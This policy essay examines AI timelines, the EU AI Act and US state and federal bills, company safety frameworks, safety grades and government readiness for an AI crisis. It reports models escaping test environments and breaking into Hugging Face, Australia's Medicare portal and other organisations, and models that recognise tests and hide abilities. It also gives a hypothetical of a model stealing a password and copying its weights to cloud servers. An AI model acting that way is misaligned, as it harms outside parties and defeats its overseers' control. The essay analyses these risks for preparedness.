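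The argument can hold even if the forecasts are wrong by a large margin, but not by an unlimited one. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if AI progress slowed a hundredfold, total research effort would still grow much faster than before. But at that slower rate, 24% a year, effort would grow only about ninefold in a decade, far short of 600-fold.

The forecast of a compressed decade also assumes that AI first matches all human researchers combined, and it treats this as likely within two decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. If that gap lasts, the compressed decade may start much later than the rise in test scores suggests.

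The definition of a century of progress is another weakness. MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress over all fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for none in medicine. AI made spectacular progress in mathematics in 2026, but a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, did not create an emergency. Governments have more reason to worry about weapons, drugs and factories, where the pace of progress depends more on experiments and equipment. The extra factor allowed for these fields is an assumption, and the case for a dangerous decade depends heavily on it.

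Still, this reasoning does not depend on a particular year. If AI matched human research effort in 2045 instead of 2030, the fast decade would begin later and could be just as fast. People also could not leave all the problems for better AI to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that reforming slow-moving institutions and agreeing to share power are feasible only before that decade begins. An agreement to share power is presumably easiest to reach while nobody knows who will end up with the power.

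### Does slow diffusion leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy and society over decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates the invention of AI methods, the building of products, people's decisions to use them, and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A review on the legal site Jotwell gives an example: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms widely adopt the tool. On this view, institutions can adapt along the way, and drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

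In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute the popular evidence that AI is spreading fast. Many of ChatGPT's first 100 million users were curious early adopters, and a year later the number had apparently only doubled. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users ran one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old, and AI use has grown a great deal since, but they show that people can have a tool for a long time without using it much.

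This is a good argument about jobs, but it does not apply to misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also written for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can build up its defences.

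Institutions that are slow to adopt new technology will also be slow to protect themselves against AI-assisted hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of obstacles to adoption include air traffic control, which still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. Slow diffusion can therefore give a labour ministry time to adapt while leaving a hospital's computers exposed to attack.

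The essay also describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome. Planners need probabilities for the alternatives too, which the two did not try to estimate. Someone could agree with them about the most likely course of events and still think there is an 18% chance of something much faster in the next four years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, meaning that AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan told the Seoul audience that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such break with the past, and added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research does not show that the break has come, but it makes it less remote. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI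 is not normal technology*, objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is right as a matter of logic, since earlier technologies such as electric motors did not design better versions of themselves.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI to develop over the next few decades. If this reading is right, some of the dispute between him and many of his opponents may only be about when such AI will arrive.

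Narayanan and Kapoor now agree more with the people they criticise about how prepared the world is. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling for dramatic institutional change and describing resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. In the essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' efforts to build resilience so far "underwhelming". They still reject much of what their opponents propose.

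### Can early rules do more harm than good?

The case against acting early is mostly about regulation. Sarma and colleagues warn that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a start-up out of business, and that limits on open-source models could leave a few laboratories with most of the power. Badly written rules might also stop defenders from using today's AI. Some of the damage would go unmeasured, because nobody can count the inventions that people did not pursue.

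Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a precedent. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments lifted the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so keeping the restrictions would have made a great deal of crime easier.

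They think restrictions on AI models would buy little time. Models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government that wanted to keep a capability out of circulation would have to control more and more of what people build and publish. How useful a few months' delay would be depends on how long the preparations take. It wouldn't help a programme that takes four years, but it could be enough for a software company to fix a flaw before attackers find it.

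Much of the preparation would not restrict AI developers. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better, and they want schools, hospitals and power grids to get help finding security holes. People who fear bad rules also have some reason to start early. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments neglect this work, events will force them to adopt restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. They recall that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite spurred the growth of government surveillance in the United States.

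The objection still holds against bans and licences for AI models. Anyone who proposes them has to show what the delay would achieve and where the controls would stop.

### Can a small chance of disaster justify any expense?

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the cost comparison can justify almost any spending if taken far enough, because people can defend each extra precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

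The four-year measure shows how this happens. With a median wait of 14 years, there is a 15% chance that AI arrives in the years when an early start would matter. Suppose there is then a 5% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the measure would prevent it one time in five. An early start is worth up to

0.15 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 trillion = $1.5 billion

If someone now says that the disaster could be human extinction and puts the loss at $1,000 trillion, the same formula justifies spending $1.5 trillion on one measure, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI or the measure.

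A planner can avoid this by asking how much a measure would reduce the danger and what else the money could do. Precautions against AI compete for money with precautions against pandemics and war, which could also cause enormous losses. The case for preparing does not depend on the extreme figures. An 18% chance of advanced AI within four years is not tiny, and fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment would be costly enough to justify a good deal of work.

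For a slow measure, an eight-year disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive may matter less than a disagreement about whether the measure works. In the formula, shortening the median wait from 14 years to six raises the result from $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion, whereas doubling the chance that the measure works raises it to $3 billion.

### Forecasts that hasten what they predict

AI forecasts can affect the progress they predict. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on a computer chip. The chip industry then used it as a target when planning research and investment. Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would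 fall behind if it did not keep pace with the law.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes warnings from people such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are building the systems they warn about, as "politics masked as predictions". He argues that the warnings make company leaders look like indispensable guardians and draw attention and regulation away from present harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He notes that President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, placed its strongest duties on the developers of the most powerful models. That would be an odd result for companies trying to avoid regulation, though large ones may welcome rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow.

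These are good reasons to discount AI companies' predictions, but weaker reasons to leave hospitals and welfare systems as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more resilience, even though they think those predictions are wrong.

Whether preparing speeds up AI depends on what counts as preparation. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuous support for American AI research, whatever the timeline, to keep the country competitive. If rival governments follow the same advice, they may help bring about the early arrival of advanced AI that they are worried about. Rehearsing for a cyberattack or improving unemployment insurance carries much less of that risk.

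### What if the direction is wrong?

The most basic objection is that the forecasts are about the wrong problem. In *AI will not "launch" again*, Bryson (2026) denies that a decisive AI event is coming and lists what she considers the real dangers of the next few months, including elections, wars, environmental damage and extreme inequality. She sees plenty of work left for people to do and thinks the hard part is governing well and sharing out wealth. She is also angry that Britain spends £100 million a year on its AI Security Institute, which she regards as a home for industry lobbyists.

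Bryson's post is a short polemic and does not engage with the evidence on AI progress, which has been strong in 2026. Her point about priorities is stronger, because officials who work on AI are not working on something else. But the budget she objects to is small by the industry's standards. Sarma and colleagues put planned AI infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year, over two thousand times as much. Several of the remedies she proposes, such as redistribution and better government, would also help a country cope with rapid automation.

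The direction of AI's effects is much less certain than the direction of its abilities, as the failed prediction that AI would replace radiologists showed. A plan that depends on one occupation disappearing can therefore do harm even if AI improves as fast as its developers expect. Income support for anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, does not require the government to guess which jobs will be lost.

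## Are laws and company safety rules keeping up with AI capability?

Laws about AI models are harder to write in advance than rules for income support, because they have to define which systems they cover and what makes those systems dangerous. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and policy researchers now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change its course easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma adds the risk that a rule made too early can also become entrenched.

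Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so even careful testing can miss a dangerous ability before release. Much of the best evidence about AI models also stays inside companies. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report. A regulator without its own experts has to rely largely on what the developer chooses to tell it.

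The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* applies both sides of the dilemma, regulating too late and regulating too early, to the European Union's AI Act. The Act took over three years to pass while the technology kept advancing. The think tank also expects the Act to be difficult to amend and fears that it came too early, locking Europe into rules that may not fit how AI develops. The Act's history supports some of these concerns.

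### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and the draft had no special rules for general-purpose models like the one behind it. Negotiators later added a chapter on these models. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates since the Act became law.

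| Date | Step in EU law | Frontier AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 can write passable paragraphs; ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o solves about a third of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | AI agents reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person under 10 minutes |
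| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply, without enforcement | The best SWE-bench Verified score is about 75%; AI has just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems during a test |
| December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses apply | The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about this date |

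The Commission could not enforce any rules on frontier models until five years and three months after it proposed the Act. The rules for high-risk uses, which were the main part of the original proposal, will have taken more than six and a half years.

Those rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. The proposed delay depended on when technical standards and arrangements for checking compliance would be ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

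The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which makes the postponement law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It delays the rules for AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

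The amendment took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The fear that the Act would be hard to amend looks exaggerated, at least for amendments that give companies more time. The same regulation also banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, following a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026. European lawmakers can evidently write a new prohibition within about a year when the harm is visible and nobody wants to defend it, but they don't face the same pressure to act on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

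According to Lawfare, the delay does not directly affect the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most for advanced AI. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, have models withdrawn from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission nevertheless describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

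The first serious case has exposed a gap in what the Act covers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission's powers reach that far. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that people were already disputing in October whether the law covers models that escape from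 testing.

A research exemption made sense when an AI system in a laboratory could not harm anyone outside it. A model can now attack other companies before its developer has released it. Earlier deadlines in the Act would not have solved this problem.

The Commission also has few people for the work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months have passed without a formal investigation. The Commission may be cautious partly because President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price"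 after it announced a large fine for Google under a different law.

### American state laws and the bills in Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, in September 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

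SB 53 is newer than the AI Act and covers more of what companies do with their models internally. Companies must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. But a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The act applies from 1 January 2027.

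No equivalent federal law exists. Three major proposals were before Congress on 4 December 2026, and Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
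- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would apply at release, which is too late for an attack that starts during testing. Evaluators inside the companies would be better placed to notice one, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

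The simplified model from the previous section, which assumes the same chance of advanced AI arriving every year, makes it possible to compare these delays. The last two columns give the chance that advanced AI arrives before a measure with the same lead time is working, if lawmakers start today.

| Measure | Lead time | Median wait of 6 years | Median wait of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from bill to application | 1 year | 11% | 5% |
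| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures | 1.5 years | 16% | 7% |
| RAISE Act, from bill to application | 1.8 years | 19% | 9% |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement on frontier models | 5.3 years | 46% | 23% |

The SAFE AI Act's figure makes it look faster than it would be, because it leaves out the time Congress would take to pass the bill. California moved quickly partly because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and keep to policies that the leading ones already had, and partly because legislators had spent much of 2024 arguing over SB 1047. Counting from SB 1047, the process took almost two years. A law that set its own safety standards would probably take longer, since someone would have to write the standards and train inspectors. The EU has just postponed its high-risk rules to allow more time for that kind of work.

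### Can governments act faster?

In June 2026 the American government moved much faster than any of these legislatures. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again on 1 July. An executive order the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

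Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the administration's voluntary framework, backed by the threat of export controls, as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company could read the conditions for approval and challenge a refusal that ignored them. Companies have much less to rely on under this framework. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration would not release information on how the framework works.

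Acting quickly left the government without clear rules. Secrecy has some justification when officials are testing whether a model can help build weapons, because publishing every test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The case for also hiding who decides and how a company can appeal seems weaker. Without those rules, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials were holding back a dangerous model or punishing a company they disliked.

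June's events are still good evidence that governments can sometimes keep up with AI. The Commerce Department could act at once, without waiting for new legislation, because Congress had given it broad powers over exports years earlier for a different purpose. The EU's new power to have a model withdrawn could allow a similarly fast response, if the Commission is willing to use it.

### How company frameworks work

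Until laws catch up, most detailed rules for frontier models are ones that companies have written for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A typical framework centres on an if-then commitment, a promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Such a promise can appeal to people who disagree about timelines because it depends on what a model can do, so it works the same way whether the model arrives in 2027 or 2040.

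A company picks a type of harm, such as a biological attack, and defines a capability threshold, which is the ability that would make a model seriously useful for causing that harm. Testers then look for signs of the ability, often with easier tasks that should give an early warning. If the model reaches the threshold, or the testers cannot rule out that it has, the company must apply stronger safeguards before going further. These may include filters that block dangerous answers, or tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model. A named executive or committee makes the decision.

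Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so it released the model with its next level of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year for similar reasons. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious and sensible standard, because testers may miss a capability if they do not find the right instructions. It offers less protection if a model recognises the test and hides what it can do.

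The companies set their thresholds in different places. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, while Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". The differences are especially clear for AI that speeds up AI research. In the versions that applied in 2025:

- OpenAI's Critical level included AI that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months.
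- Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company who works remotely.
- One of Google DeepMind's levels applied when the use of AI had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That would arguably meet Google DeepMind's description, but it is well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and does not show whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Three companies could therefore each follow their own rules correctly and still reach different conclusions about the danger of models with the same abilities.

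Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies have little reason to write more precise thresholds. A firm that slows down bears the whole burden of doing so, even though everyone benefits. Precise triggers also take away the discretion that managers want when a rival is close behind. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which groups had to pay jointly to avoid a disaster. When nobody knew exactly where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Students playing for small sums differ greatly from AI companies, but the companies face the same uncertainty about where the danger begins.

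### OpenAI's slowdown and its Preparedness team

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to this and to the Hugging Face break-in. It paused reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Work involving Astra had to move to more isolated computers, and many projects stayed paused until they had moved.

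OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to other automated systems, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. Few companies would accept that expense just for appearances, and the episode is the best evidence so far that thresholds can change what a company does.

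It is also evidence that the safeguards came late. The break-in happened weeks before OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, and the company acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. OpenAI alone judged that the threshold might have been reached and decided how long to pause and when to resume. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is now one of the strongest models available to the public.

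The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and had given responsibility for biological, cyber and other risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

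News outlets that had repeated the story handled the denial differently. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web kept the original text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) under a note describing the denial, and added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

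Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks. The Next Web makes a fair case that specialists who work beside engineers may have more influence than a central team whose warnings go unread. The drawback of dividing the risks is that a model might combine abilities that look manageable one at a time, so someone needs the authority to judge them together. According to OpenAI, Jain has that authority. The August slowdown suggests that the company could still act on a warning, whatever had happened to the team.

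### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' safety practices. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey, and the institute averaged their grades. One area, "existential safety," covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI that may become more capable than people.

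| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

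Small differences in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI missed keeping its C+, which starts at 2.3, by only 0.02 points, and the top existential safety grade given in the institute's summary, a C-, doesn't match its own table. Larger gaps are more informative. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last despite working under the strictest AI law of any company in the table, which suggests that the AI Act has not yet changed its practices much.

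The index's ranking is best treated as informed opinion. It measures what experts think of a company's documented practices, so a company that publishes little will score badly even if it is careful. The institute that chose the experts campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, and the experts could weight the indicators as they liked. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the summer's break-ins or OpenAI's slowdown.

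The panel wants measurable thresholds and independent audits. The Future of Life Institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt the use of a model without the executives' agreement. Even a framework with an excellent threshold can fail if the person who wants to release the model also decides whether it has reached that threshold.

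### The retreat from promises to pause

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

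Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved some of the strictest safeguards into the second group and dropped its firm promise to pause. In return, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, a published plan for improving its safeguards, and outside review of some of its risk reports.

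Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a real problem, and Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy already allowed for it by letting the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. But the public most needs Anthropic to keep its promise when it faces competition. Outsiders may learn more from the new reports than they did from the old policy, but the reports cannot stop a training run.

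Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, says companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is a fair warning about what the written policies now permit, but it doesn't describe all the companies, since OpenAI held back work on Astra at considerable sacrifice a few weeks later.

The retreat also weakens the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework but lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. If the company relaxes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and that version becomes the one California can enforce.

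## Could governments detect and manage an AI crisis today?

Laws and company frameworks mostly aim to prevent dangerous events. If they fail, someone in government has to find out, take charge, have the legal power to act and know whom to call in other countries. A hypothetical case makes each of these easier to check.

Suppose an AI company in California is training an unreleased model. Over a weekend, the model gets an employee's password and copies its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to computers rented from cloud companies in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. It pays with stolen card details. By Monday, three copies are running, and nobody is giving them instructions.

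In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use a similar case and argue that officials can work out from it what they would need without first agreeing how likely it is. The case also has features that help defenders, because a frontier model is a very large file that needs racks of expensive chips, so copying one takes time and running it produces a bill.

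### Who would notice?

The developer has the best chance of catching the model if its monitoring covers the training run, which OpenAI's did not always do before August. The cloud companies would see only a new customer renting a lot of chips. The stolen card might expose the model sooner than anything it did with the chips.

The US government would probably be the last to find out about an AI crisis. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that government testers could examine companies' internal models only if the companies agreed. In one of their scenarios, worried employees foresee the danger but don't know whom to tell. The paper proposes regular interviews with AI researchers, inspectors based inside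 the companies, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency.

The American government has since gained early access to some models under June's voluntary framework, but only shortly before release, so it might not see a model still in training.

Officials also have to recognise the warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such signs should trigger an emergency response. An official alerted by a developer would therefore have no agreed way to tell an emergency from an ordinary bug.

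A government can go months without learning of an AI incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

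*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give developers 24 hours to report an incident to a government agency, compared with the gap of at least two months between June and September. However, the 24 hours would start only when the developer discovered the incident, so the rule would not cover incidents that the developer misses. The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU also do not require companies to tell the Australian government, and Australia's own defences had apparently not alerted it either.

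The delay seems to have done little harm in this case, but a similar delay could be disastrous if a model were copying itself. If the three copies in the imagined case could steal enough money to double their number every week, there would be 1,536 of them after nine weeks.

### Who would be in charge?

In the first hours, the event would look like an ordinary cyberattack, and many countries have teams to handle those. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review and classed 204 of them, or nearly four a week, as nationally significant, according to POST, the research office that advises the British Parliament on science. With that experience, the centre's staff would know how to trace an intruder and contact a hosting company.

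The difficulty starts when officials suspect that no person is behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise simulating this situation, which RAND ran in 2025 with four groups playing senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who had launched it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

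What the players wanted to do depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |
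| Unknown | Strengthen the defences of infrastructure and military communications, and isolate data centres that may be compromised |

A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for help, so a wrong guess in the first week about the source of an attack could do more damage than the attack itself. The players wanted a way to trace AI attacks quickly. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

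They also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out. In October 2025, the same month as the exercise report, RAND published an outline of a response plan for loss of control. A government would still have to decide who does what.

The exercise is weaker evidence about containment. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. Many players thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario they were given, the agents were already everywhere.

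The American government's planning had a similar gap. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues found that the National Preparedness Report, which reviews how ready the country is for disasters, did not mention AI risks, and that agencies' responsibilities were unclear. They recommended a dedicated emergency unit, plans for particular scenarios and regular drills. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more emphasis on responding to AI incidents, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on national security, argued that a government that puts innovation first still needs to prepare. But The Future Society says that no federal plan covers a system crossing a dangerous capability threshold.

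### What could they legally do?

Wasil and colleagues suggest that within 48 hours of spotting a model that is improving itself dangerously, the government should halt its development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. In the imagined case the weights are already gone, so the first two steps would be much less useful.

Powers over the developer are also of limited use by then. The Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June because Anthropic still controlled them. The European Commission can have a model taken off the market, but that power does not obviously help with a model that was never on the market. In the imagined case, officials would need cloud companies to hand over their records and switch off the right machines.

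Most cloud companies would probably do this as soon as they were asked, because they don't want to host a stolen model. Legal powers matter more in harder cases. For example, the model might have moved onto the servers of a hospital that cannot safely go offline, or the cloud company might doubt the evidence and fear that its customers will sue.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon summarises its proposals in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. An AI bill would require companies to report serious incidents and, in an emergency, let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. The centre also wanted regular tests of the country's response, with the leading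 AI companies taking part.

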